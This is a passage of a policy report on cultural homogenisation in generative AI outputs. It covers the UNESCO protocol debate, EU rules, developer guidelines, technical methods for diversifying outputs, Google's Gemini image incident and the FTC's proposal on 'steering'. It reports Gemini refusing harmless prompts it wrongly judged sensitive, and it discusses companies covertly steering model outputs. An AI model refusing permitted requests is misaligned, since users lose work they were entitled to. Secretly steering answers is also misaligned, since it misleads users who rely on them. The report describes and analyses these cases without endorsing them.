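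In its written comments, IFCCD argues that international law contains no right to use AI, and that artists instead need a right to refuse it. It objects to clauses that would have states make AI tools easier to obtain, promote responsible AI dubbing and translation, or support funding for cultural projects that integrate AI. It also says that generative AI tools often reinforce homogenisation.

The International Authors Forum's *Joint Advocacy for Operational Guidelines under the 2005 Convention* applies this argument to training data. IFCCD and several international bodies of writers, musicians and rights holders signed the statement. They regard homogenisation as a serious problem but reject giving good data to lightly regulated companies as the solution. They want states to focus on governance and a diversity of models. The signatories do not all oppose the draft equally. In its own submission,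 the International Authors Forum (2026) welcomed the proposed changes as timely.

The signatories are probably right that more data will not be enough. Their case against public support for AI is weaker where a language has few books. Jambu reports that RobotsMali, an educational organisation in Mali, made over 140 Bambara children's books in less than a year with the help of AI. IFCCD wants governments to reserve public support for works that result from a human creative process, which might exclude books like these.

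A publicly backed model could meet some of the signatories' concerns. In February 2026 Chile unveiled Latam-GPT, an open model. About sixty institutions in fifteen countries helped develop it, partly to better reflect Latin America's history, cultures and languages. It gives users an alternative to the largest companies' models, though its stories may not be more varied than theirs.

### The proposed protocol

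Guidelines are not binding, so IFCCD and many governments want an additional protocol, a separate agreement under the Convention that would bind the states that ratify it. Support for a protocol has grown quickly. IFCCD recorded that in February 2025 the committee adopted ten of an expert group's eleven recommendations on the digital environment, all except the one for a protocol.

In June 2025 the full conference of parties again took up the idea of a binding protocol. IFCCD announced that the parties had committed to continuing efforts towards one. The Canadian coalition CDCE described the commitment more exactly, as one to analyse whether a protocol was desirable and what other legal options existed. In their resolution, the parties asked UNESCO's secretariat to present a preliminary study in February 2026, according to IFCCD (2025).

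CDCE (2026) reported near-unanimous support for a protocol at that meeting, including from Canada and Québec. In *Preliminary study on feasible legal options for the implementation of the Convention*, IFCCD's representative, Laforce (2026), spoke of a "near-consensus". IFCCD later wrote that the committee had agreed to recommend that the conference of parties adopt a protocol. The summary in UNESCO's *Nineteenth session of the Intergovernmental Committee* (2026) mentions only that the committee reviewed the results of the study. These accounts are compatible, but states can support a protocol long before they agree on its contents.

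No protocol is in force as of early December 2026, and negotiations may not have begun. On 24 July 2026, Morin-Desailly was still asking the French government to press the EU's institutions to open negotiations. The next formal step is the 2027 conference of parties. Under IFCCD's 2025 timetable, the parties could adopt a protocol in 2029, and a campaign to persuade states to ratify it would start only then.

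At a summit in Phnom Penh in November 2026, leaders of French-speaking countries said that digital technologies had raised fears of cultural homogenisation and linguistic uniformity. Their declaration, OIF's *Appel de Phnom Penh* (2026), also reaffirmed the Francophonie's work on discoverability.

If states do agree on a protocol, it may still not require AI outputs to be diverse. Morin-Desailly proposes five aims for it:

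- more transparency about the algorithms that influence access to cultural content
- better access to local and national works and to works from diverse cultures
- fair pay for creators and rights holders
- support for independent human production and a plurality of cultural expressions
- full application of public cultural policies online.

The IFCCD wants a protocol to cover generative AI explicitly, along with discoverability, linguistic diversity and platform transparency. Both proposals mainly aim to protect human culture from competition, and Morin-Desailly's draft would also have governments prevent synthetic content from replacing human works. More varied outputs would not clearly serve that aim, because a chatbot that could write convincing scenes from every tradition would compete with more writers than one that could write only about white weddings.

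### Multiplicity

Shur-Ofry is more concerned with what users see than with who earns a living from culture. Familiar principles of AI governance, such as transparency and explainability, do not stop a system from narrowing what users see. For example, a company could explain why its chatbot always recommends the same ten novels, but the chatbot would still recommend only those ten.

Multiplicity can mean showing users other options or only telling them that other options exist, and showing them requires much more. If a chatbot had to show options, it might answer a request for a wedding scene with short scenes from four traditions. If it only had to tell the user about them, it could write its usual scene and add that weddings vary and that it can write others.

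An alert is simple to add, and it doesn't spoil a story with too many alternatives. But users can easily ignore it, as they do cookie notices. Even a user who reads it may be too attached to the first version to want another. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers tended to stay close to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests this could happen.

Shur-Ofry would implement the principle partly through product design, for instance by making it easy for users to raise a model's temperature or by having answers mention that other answers exist. She also wants people to learn enough about AI to look for alternatives themselves. A legislature could require developers or deployers to adopt the design measures. It would then have to decide which requests call for alternatives, since some questions, such as what the capital of France is, have only one correct answer.

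The proposal also includes access to a second AI opinion, as a patient might consult another doctor. No single company can provide this, so it would fall largely to governments to keep enough different systems available and make it easy to switch between them.

Consulting a second AI model is useful only if its answer can differ from the first one's. Nearly all the models Parikh tested named the oak, whichever company had made them, so a market with many products may still offer few different answers. A model with different training data and aims, as Latam-GPT's developers intend theirs to have, might add more variety than another general assistant from a large company. A regulator would need to compare the models' outputs to find out whether it does.

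Multiplicity is a scholar's proposal and is not binding. It doesn't specify how many options there must be or how much they must differ. This makes it flexible, but also lets a company satisfy it easily, for example with four similar depictions of a wedding.

### The EU AI Act and the video quota

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act cites seven ethical principles that an expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2019. One of them, "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", means developing and using AI in a way that includes diverse actors and promotes equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity.

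Recitals give the reasons for a law and help courts interpret it, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that they have no binding force of their own. Recital 27 also describes the principles as non-binding and encourages companies to use them in voluntary codes of conduct and standards. A developer would therefore not breach the recital if its model, when asked to write about weddings, wrote only about white weddings. The recital also does not specify whether promoting cultural diversity concerns a company's staff, its data or its outputs.

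The Act's binding rules do not fill this gap. Article 10 requires the data used to develop high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative, including of the people on whom the system will be used, and regulators can impose fines for violations. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, but not writing stories. Developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training content. The summary could help outsiders see whose culture is missing, but developers do not have to add what is missing.

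The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as amended in 2018, requires on-demand video services to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works and to display those works prominently. Member states write this into national law, and national regulators enforce it. Services with a small audience or low turnover are exempt. Under the Commission's guidelines, regulators calculate the share by number of titles, counting each season of a series as one title. A service with 5,000 titles therefore needs at least 1,500 European ones, and ten seasons of one European detective series would count as ten of them.

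The quota shows that lawmakers can set a numerical target for cultural diversity and require companies to meet it. Morin-Desailly presents the campaign for a UNESCO protocol as continuing France's and Europe's work on this directive. However, the quota is workable because of two features of video that generative AI lacks.

A regulator can inspect a video service's list of titles, but a chatbot has no such list because it produces outputs only when people ask for them. The mix of outputs depends on the requests as well as on the model. If half the users in a country asked for Hindu weddings by name, half the wedding scenes might be Hindu even if the model's default was a white wedding.

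The directive also defines a European work mainly by where its producers, authors and crew are based, and hardly by its content. A Danish company's film can count even if it is about Texan ranchers, and setting a Hollywood studio's romance in Paris normally does not make it a European work. Regulators therefore do not have to decide what makes a story European. An AI-generated scene has no author based in a particular country, so a similar quota for AI would have to go by what the scene depicts. Someone would have to decide what makes a wedding Tamil, and whether the part-qipao, part-kimono dress counts as Chinese, Japanese or neither.

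Even for video, a service could meet the 30% share with European titles from only two or three large countries, and subscribers might watch hardly any of them. The duty to give European titles prominence is meant to get more people to watch them, but the directive sets no numerical target for it.

### What developers promise

Developers can go further than the law requires. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that explains how it wants its general-access Claude models to think and act, and that it uses in training them. In it, Anthropic considers the effects of one system talking to a very large number of people. It asks Claude to avoid encouraging a homogenisation of views, to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and to act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept.

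The constitution's more concrete instructions are about opinions. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested political questions and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This is close to Overton pluralism. A deployer can change some of these defaults, for example to have Claude argue one side for debate practice. The instructions are much less relevant to a request for a wedding scene, because a model can be balanced about abortion and still give every wedding the same setting.

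OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a similar emphasis. Under the 2025 versions, a model should by default describe significant views on a contested topic fairly, and it should generally present a perspective from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion if a user asks. The second instruction is a form of steerable pluralism. Developers also have a commercial reason to promise balance, since the US government requires the models it buys to be politically neutral. However, political neutrality is a different aim from cultural variety.

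Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite these documents at any time, and users have no procedure for complaining that a model has fallen short of them. A regulator might act against a company whose public promises misled its customers, but this would be difficult with a promise to be wary of flattening diversity, because the constitution does not specify a test, reference set or score for judging failure.

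## Ways to make outputs more diverse

The companies behind an AI system can change its prompt, its sampling settings, the number of models it consults or how they train those models. Changing a prompt costs almost nothing. Training requires a lot of computing power and access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many deployers lack this access because they rent a model from its developer and can only send it requests. The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with image methods last.

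| Change | What it mainly adds | Possible without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for originality, or assigning personas | Variety | Yes |
| Raising the temperature | Variety, some of it only in wording | Yes, if the developer offers the setting |
| Pooling general-purpose models | A little variety | Yes |
| Adding models trained on particular communities' texts | Representation | Mostly |
| Training with a reward for variety | Variety | No |
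| Training with a reward for covering a list of views | Representation of the views on the list | No |
| Steering image generation by a diversity score | Variety, and some representation if real photographs guide it | No |

### Changing the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, using twelve topics and fifteen models. The simplest asked for a "creative" metaphor. Others asked for one without clichés, suggested drawing on an unexpected domain, or cast the model as a poet. The last told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

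Each rewording raised the embedding-based diversity scores in at least 79% of comparisons. The number of ideas did not clearly rise, even with the poet prompt, but the most common idea became less dominant. With the strongest rewordings, its share of the answers that the labelling model could sort fell from 48% to about 35%. The share of answers that the model could not sort roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality.

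The experiment was part of a disagreement about who should act. Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that developers needed to change how they train models, because users should not have to find and configure the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that better prompts need not burden users, because a company can put the instruction in the system prompt (the standing text placed before every conversation) or reword requests automatically. In their revised text, Jiang and colleagues still warn that relying on such methods alone would put much of the work on users.

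Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the burden, but a standing instruction has other drawbacks. It applies to a question about the capital of France as well as to a request for a poem, unless the company sorts requests first. NoveltyBench also found that a system prompt asking for novelty had only a marginal effect on the number of distinct answers. Rewording users' requests without telling them can cause problems too, as it has for makers of image tools.

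Giving a model personas seems to diversify its outputs more than a general request for originality does. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted the ideas by field, psychological need and type of product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, and GPT-4o's covered 89. GPT-4o's ideas also covered 208 when each session had a different persona drawn at random from a large collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs produced only 164 combinations.

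A persona makes sessions differ from one another, but it can narrow the ideas within a session because the model keeps writing from the same point of view. Deng and colleagues countered this by having the model write short titles and revise them to be more different from one another before expanding them into full ideas. When they combined personas with this revision step, the model's ideas were more diverse than people's. A deployer could therefore use personas to vary ideas between users, and add the revision step to vary the ideas each user gets.

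The need for such methods may be growing. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, the first ideas from ten default sessions covered about four of the 28 categories, compared with nearly nine for GPT-4o and 14 for people.

Personas are riskier for cultural content than for fitness products. A deployer could vary wedding scenes by attaching "a grandmother in Chennai" to one request and "a fisherman in Lima" to the next. But models that receive only a short profile tend to exaggerate differences between groups, as Chen and colleagues found with survey answers, so the scenes could be caricatures.

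### Sampling settings

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of the next word:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

Here T is the temperature. Suppose a model is completing "Time is a" and gives "river" a probability of 80%, "thief" 15% and "weaver" 5%. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At a temperature of 2, they become 59%, 26% and 15%, and at 0.5, "river" rises to 96%.

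A real model chooses among tens of thousands of words, most of which would make no sense in a given place, and a high temperature makes those words more likely too. Min-p sampling aims to prevent this by excluding any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. If the fraction is 0.1 and "river" has a probability of 80%, the cut-off is 8%, which excludes "weaver" but not "thief". If the most likely word had a probability of only 20%, the cut-off would be 2% and more words would remain.

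When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p with a temperature of 2, fewer pairs of answers were nearly identical, but most were still very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result is weak evidence about other methods, because min-p may not increase diversity. They cite an earlier paper in which some of them reanalysed human ratings collected by min-p's inventors and found no advantage for min-p over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them.

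Raising the temperature makes a model's choice of each word more random, but it doesn't necessarily bring new ideas. A single word may determine an answer's main idea. If "river" has a probability of 99% at that point and "thief" has 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 only lowers "river" to 91%. The wording of the rest of the answer also becomes more erratic, so the user still gets mostly descriptions of rivers, but odder ones.

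Experiments suggest that the benefit of a higher temperature depends on the model and the task:

- *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports on conversations between models. Middle temperatures generally produced the largest shifts in meaning within a conversation, perhaps because the highest ones made it too incoherent to develop a new direction.
- *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce answers in given random proportions, reports that higher temperatures usually helped. With the small model OLMo-3 7B, however, answers far outside the correct range remained common.
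- In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models stood in for groups of survey respondents. Higher temperatures made them less likely to give the same answer every time, but more likely to give invalid ones.

A deployer whose product runs at a low temperature can make its outputs considerably more diverse by raising the temperature to 1. Raising it further has less certain benefits, and Deng and colleagues could not make model outputs as diverse as people's by adjusting temperature. Some products and models have no temperature setting.

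Varying a model's starting point may diversify its outputs more than varying its choice of words. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote their reasoning in various languages before answering. At a temperature of 1, this gave about as much diversity as reasoning in English at a temperature of 2. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports that randomly changing a logic puzzle's presentation usually broadened the answers more than raising the temperature did. Logic puzzles are very different from wedding scenes, but random personas also vary the starting point.

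### Consulting more than one model

Pooling answers from several models adds variety only if the models differ. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) asked models to list three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. They asked each model each question ten times, which gave about 30 items per model for each question. For six of the models, they also raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1 and added the words "Answer from diverse perspectives". The table gives the number of different historical figures named.

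| Change | One model, average out of about 30 | Six models pooled, out of about 180 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 10 |
| Higher temperature | 7.8 | 19 |
| Added words | 6.7 | 21 |
| Both | 13.3 | 37 |

Without other changes, six models together named only ten people in 180 answers, while ten users of the social network X named 25 in 28 answers to the same question. With both changes, the pooled models named more people than the humans did, but largely because they gave over six times as many answers. The effective number, calculated from the published entropy figures, was about 18 for this pool and 24 for the humans. The human sample is tiny and the models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact gap means little today. But models still overlap, as the many oaks in Parikh's census showed.

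The extra variety did little to improve representation. Shur-Ofry and colleagues found that the television series were almost all in English whatever they changed. A user might therefore see many more titles but no Nigerian or Korean ones. However, the share of women among the historical figures rose from 17% to 30% in the six models with both changes.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a way to pool models that differ by design. The researchers took a small open model and trained six copies of it, each on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. These "community models" then advised a larger general model in one of three ways, which match the three kinds of pluralism:

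1. For Overton pluralism, every community model comments on the question and the large model combines the comments into one answer.
2. For steerable pluralism, the large model picks the comment that best reflects the perspective the user asked for, and bases its answer on it.
3. For distributional pluralism, the large model calculates the probability of each answer separately for each comment. The system then averages these probabilities, weighted by each community's share of the population.

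A deployer can use the first two with a rented model, because they require only text. The third also needs the model's probabilities for its answers, which not every developer provides.

The system covered more of the values in a reference set than the large models did alone. Its match with survey answers improved most for the United States (25.8%) and least for Nigeria (9.3%), probably because the community models were trained mainly on American material. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African customs brought the answers for Nigeria and Kenya an average of 6.7% closer to the surveys, without making the other countries' answers worse. One model for all of Africa is very coarse, but the design would also allow a separate model for Yoruba speakers. A community could in principle train and control such a model itself, which would partly meet IFCCD's demand for consent.

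But the large model still writes the final answer, and on average only about half of the community models' comments were reflected in it. More capable general models have also reduced the system's advantage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) rebuilt the system with a newer large model and compared it with GPT-5.4, prompted only to present several perspectives. Both scored 39.2 for covering the reference views. That test did not focus on poorly documented cultures, where a dedicated model may still help most.

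### Rewarding variety in training

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Jiang and colleagues offered no evidence that a change in training would work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, provide some. Their method, DARLING, gives a model more credit for a good answer if its other answers to the same prompt are different:

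1. The model writes several answers to one prompt, eight in the main experiments.
2. A classifier compares the answers in pairs and groups those with the same meaning.
3. Each answer gets a diversity score, the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", those two score 2/3 and the others score 1.
4. A second model, trained on human preferences, rates each answer's quality.
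5. The reward is the quality rating multiplied by the diversity score. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the two "bug" jokes have a quality of 0.9, a third joke 0.8 and a fourth, which is barely a joke, 0.3. A reward for quality alone would favour the "bug" jokes. With DARLING, the rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, so training favours the third joke most. The fourth is as unusual as the third, but its reward is lower because DARLING multiplies diversity by quality.

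Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. They measured variety with NoveltyBench and had another AI model judge the creative writing.

| Model and score | Before | Quality reward only | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, different answers out of ten | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, creative writing | 636 | 659 | 905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, different answers out of ten | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
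| Llama 3.3 70B, creative writing | 737 | 1,261 | 1,531 |

By these measures, increasing variety did not reduce quality. Li and colleagues suggest that the diversity reward made the models explore more during training and so find better answers. However, the variety scores may overstate the method's benefit, because its classifier was trained on the same human judgements as the one in NoveltyBench. The quality scores all come from AI judges.

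One example also hints that training could make the model worse at following instructions, which these scores could fail to measure. A user asked for a single shop for leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with several lines of reasons.

This reward doesn't favour any particular group, so a set of stories about white-gown weddings could get the highest diversity score if their plots differ. The quality model may also give lower scores to unfamiliar ceremonies.

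Fu and colleagues aim more directly at representation. They train a model to list several perspectives on a question and then summarise them, using this reward:

reward = up to 1.5 for coverage + up to 0.3 for uniqueness + up to 0.2 for format

For coverage, each listed perspective can match only one reference view. Uniqueness is the share of listed perspectives that remain after merging near-duplicates. Without the uniqueness reward, the model's answers kept getting longer during training, because extra text could raise coverage.

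A trained model with 8 billion weights scored 47.2 for covering the reference views, ahead of GPT-5.4's 39.2. Fu and colleagues also used an adapted version of OvertonBench, with an AI judge instead of human raters. On that test, training raised the score from 0.337 to 0.428, just below GPT-5.4's 0.441.

Giving variety too much weight in this method reduces representation. On questions with five reference views, weighting coverage and uniqueness equally raised the uniqueness score from 97.7 to 99.0 but cut the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7. The model's perspectives differed more from one another but matched fewer of the reference views.

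A language model generated the reference views. People from various backgrounds checked them, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the views may still favour majority values. A developer who wanted to protect non-dominant values would need to start with a better list of views.

### Steering image generation

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that intervenes during these steps. At every fifth step, the method estimates what the finished picture will look like and calculates the Vendi score of that estimate together with the pictures already made. It then adjusts the picture slightly to raise the score, so each new cooking pot differs from the earlier ones.

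This nudge alone can also make pictures different by making them wrong. It gave some objects unrealistic shapes and colours, and turned some pictures into black-and-white photographs. Askari Hemmat and colleagues therefore added a second nudge, which keeps the picture close to a few real photographs of the object, usually two. They tested both nudges on everyday objects in different world regions, with prompts such as "car in Africa", and compared the results with photographs that people in those regions had taken.

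| Guidance | Coverage of real photographs | Realism | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.337 | 0.413 | 0.242 |
| Diversity score | 0.470 | 0.349 | 0.180 |
| Real photographs | 0.464 | 0.431 | 0.261 |
| Both | 0.493 | 0.424 | 0.254 |

The diversity score improved coverage but reduced realism and accuracy. The real photographs improved coverage almost as much without reducing either, so they probably account for most of the combined result. This fits the finding by Rege and colleagues that an image set's Vendi score was almost unrelated to whether local people recognised their culture in it. The scores here are also automatic, and Askari Hemmat and colleagues say human evaluation is still necessary.

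The method requires no retraining, but it changes the picture during generation, so only companies that run the model themselves can use it. A deployer that rents an image generator can instead describe an object in more detail in the prompt. This may not help if the model has never learned what the object looks like, as the pictures of banku showed.

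## Conflicts with accuracy and political neutrality

Making pictures more varied can also make them wrong, as Askari Hemmat and colleagues found with everyday objects. Such errors matter much more when companies vary the people in their pictures. One such attempt produced pictures so plainly false that Google suspended the feature. The US government has since adopted or proposed rules against AI systems that put ideology before accuracy. A US diversity duty would have to fit with those rules and with the constitution's protection of free speech.

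### What OpenAI and Google changed

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how its image generator drew people (ForkLog, *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*, 2022). According to OpenAI's announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the new technique applies when a prompt such as "firefighter" mentions a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It applied the technique "at the system level", which suggests that it changed something around the model, such as the prompt, and did not retrain the model.

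In OpenAI's test, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This ratio doesn't show how diverse the pictures became, because a rise from 1% to 12% of users would produce it, as would one from 8% to 96%. Users' impressions also can't show whether the pictures matched the world's population. The announcement reports no test of whether the technique ever varied people when it shouldn't have.

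Google ran into this problem after it added image generation to its chatbot, Gemini, in early February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes the outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong' following widely panned image*.

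Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning did not allow for cases that clearly should not show a range. Separately, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

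Raghavan did not describe the tuning in detail, so the exact cause of the false pictures is not public. However, a condition like OpenAI's could easily produce such an error. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" specifies neither race nor gender, so a system that varied both whenever a prompt left them out would vary them here too, although nearly all German soldiers in 1943 were white men.

### Open requests, fixed requests and historical fact

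Raghavan's account implies a distinction between three kinds of request:

- An open request leaves an attribute to the system. "Someone walking a dog" could be anyone.
- A fixed request names the attribute. Raghavan's examples are "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog", and Google accepts that users should get what they asked for.
- A request about a historical or cultural context may name no attribute, but it refers to real people, events or traditions, and the facts about them supply what the prompt leaves out.

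The distinction works better for single attributes than for whole requests, although Raghavan does not extend it this way. The prompt "A white veterinarian with a dog" specifies the person's race but not their gender, age or country. A diversity duty could apply to every attribute that the user's words and the relevant facts leave open.

| Request | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
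| "A firefighter" | The job | Race, gender, age, country |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | Race, job, the dog | Gender, age, country |
| "Queen Victoria's wedding" | The couple, the year, the white dress | The moment shown, the viewpoint |
| "The murder of Julius Caesar as a modern story" | The main events and relationships | Country, ethnicity, gender, setting |

Historical accuracy can require variety across a set of pictures but not within each one. About a tenth of Union soldiers in the American Civil War were Black, so a large set of pictures of Union soldiers in which every man was white would wrongly exclude them. But Black soldiers served in separate regiments, so a picture of Black and white privates lined up together would usually be inaccurate.

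Accuracy can also matter for open requests. Most firefighters are men, while about half of the world's population is female. If a system matched OpenAI's stated target, women would appear in about half of its pictures of firefighters. None of these pictures would be false, but someone who saw a thousand of them might get the wrong idea of how many firefighters are women. That matters if the user wants to know what fire crews look like, but it hardly matters if the user needs a character for a story.

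The distinction is harder to apply to a modern retelling of a historical story. Suppose a user asks for the murder of Julius Caesar as a modern story. A system that looked only for historical names might keep the togas and the Senate despite the word "modern". A system that treated all fiction as open might drop the conspiracy. The user probably wants to keep the events and relationships, so that allies, including a friend, kill a leader who has become too powerful. The rest is open. The story could take place in a Lagos bank or a Lima football club, and the leader could be a woman. A diversity duty could reasonably apply to those choices.

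The request "Illustrate Caesar's murder for my school" is harder, because the picture could be for a history lesson or for a play with a modern cast. When the purpose is unclear, it seems safer to keep to the historical record and offer to reimagine the scene. A false picture can mislead people who never saw the prompt, while a user who wanted something freer can ask again. The drawback is that people who want to reimagine history have to say so every time. If a user does ask for a Black Viking, the system should draw one, because the user has specified the character's race.

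Any system that applies these distinctions will sometimes sort requests wrongly. If it handled ten million requests a day for pictures of people and sorted 99.9% of them correctly, it would still get 10,000 wrong each day, and users would share the worst results. A company could avoid most of these errors by refusing every request that mentions race or history, but refusing too many requests was Gemini's other failure.

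### The US rules for government purchases

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its opening section cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings. The order covers large language models that federal agencies buy. The White House budget office put it into practice with memorandum M-26-04, signed by its director, Russell Vought. The memorandum, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the order's two principles:

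- Truth-seeking: models must answer truthfully when users seek factual information or analysis. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: developers must not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

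Agencies must require compliance with these principles in their contracts. At a minimum, they must request an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for system prompts, bias test results and details of any changes made to comply with another government's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

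The memorandum sets no minimum score for neutrality. It does not apply to national security systems, and for image generators it only asks agencies to use its guidance on documentation "where practicable". It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Companies can still sell other models to the public, but a developer that wants one model for all its customers may well build it to suit the government.

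### The FTC's proposal on steering

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has proposed a theory that would reach beyond government purchases. In December 2025 a second order, Executive Order 14365, directed it to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe summarises it in Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*. The FTC's reasoning has four steps:

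1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems. They thereby represent, explicitly or by implication, that the systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the objective they give it and, in general, to be accurate.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards some other objective, without adequate disclosure, misleads those consumers.
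4. This is probably a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act, whatever the company's motive.

One of the FTC's examples is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". Another is a company that changes its model's outputs because of a state law. The FTC cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. Colorado had already replaced that act with an amended version in May. Errors caused by technical limits, commonly called hallucinations, do not count as steering.

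A company can avoid liability by disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for and expect. The disclosure has to be clear, prominent and persistent enough to change those expectations, so a sentence in the terms of service would not suffice. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be enough.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August, with no effective date. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC intends to apply Section 5. It would not have the force of law, and a court could reject the FTC's interpretation.

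### Support for the proposal

The FTC (2026) argues that distorting outputs for undisclosed ideological ends may contradict what companies tell consumers about how well their systems work. It also cites a developer's finding that consumers accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time. Consumers who rarely check are unlikely to notice that a company has steered the answers. Few people would notice a history summary that left out inconvenient events, though almost anyone could see that Gemini's images of soldiers were wrong.

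The lawyer Bilal Sayyed agrees with part of this case. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he argues that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if a company has designed it to pursue unexpected objectives. He also endorses the exclusion of hallucinations and the rule that good motives do not excuse deception. Two think tanks share the FTC's concerns about state laws but want it to use its own powers sparingly. The Cato Institute thinks the FTC is right to highlight the free-speech problems with such laws, while R Street worries about the growing patchwork of state rules and opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government.

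The FTC has offered little evidence that companies do what it fears. All but one of its examples are hypothetical, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026). Sayyed points out that the agency's main evidence of secret ideological training is one news report about an employee's remarks. He adds that the 90% figure shows people rely on AI, but not what they expect of its training. They might equally expect a company to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

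### Replies from the states and advocacy groups

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and twenty colleagues from other states and the District of Columbia urged the FTC not to adopt the statement. They argue that there is no neutral output for a company to distort, because developers' choices of data and training always influence what a model produces. OpenAI's experience supports this argument. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data had created or amplified demographic biases in the model, which OpenAI then had to correct.

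The attorneys general also argue that correcting bias can improve accuracy. They cite a genetic risk tool that was less accurate for non-white patients because most of its data came from one racial group. The example is good, but they go too far in concluding that changes made to prevent harm or comply with the law do not reduce accuracy. Google changed Gemini to serve a wider range of users, and some of its pictures became less accurate as a result. Whether a correction helps depends on what it changes and on whether there is a fact to get right.

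Like the FTC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) starts from what a reasonable consumer expects. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so a company that obeys them does not deceive anyone. It adds that discrimination by an AI system may itself be an unfair practice under Section 5, because people who lose a job or a home to a biased system suffer a substantial injury, usually cannot avoid it, and get no benefit that outweighs it. EPIC and the attorneys general both insist that the FTC cannot override state law with a policy statement.

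EPIC's argument about discrimination is persuasive for hiring or housing, where an AI system helps decide how someone is treated, but it offers less support for requiring AI systems to vary the stories they write. Someone whose story has the same white wedding as everyone else's may feel excluded, but they have not lost a job, and no long-established civil rights law entitles them to a different scene.

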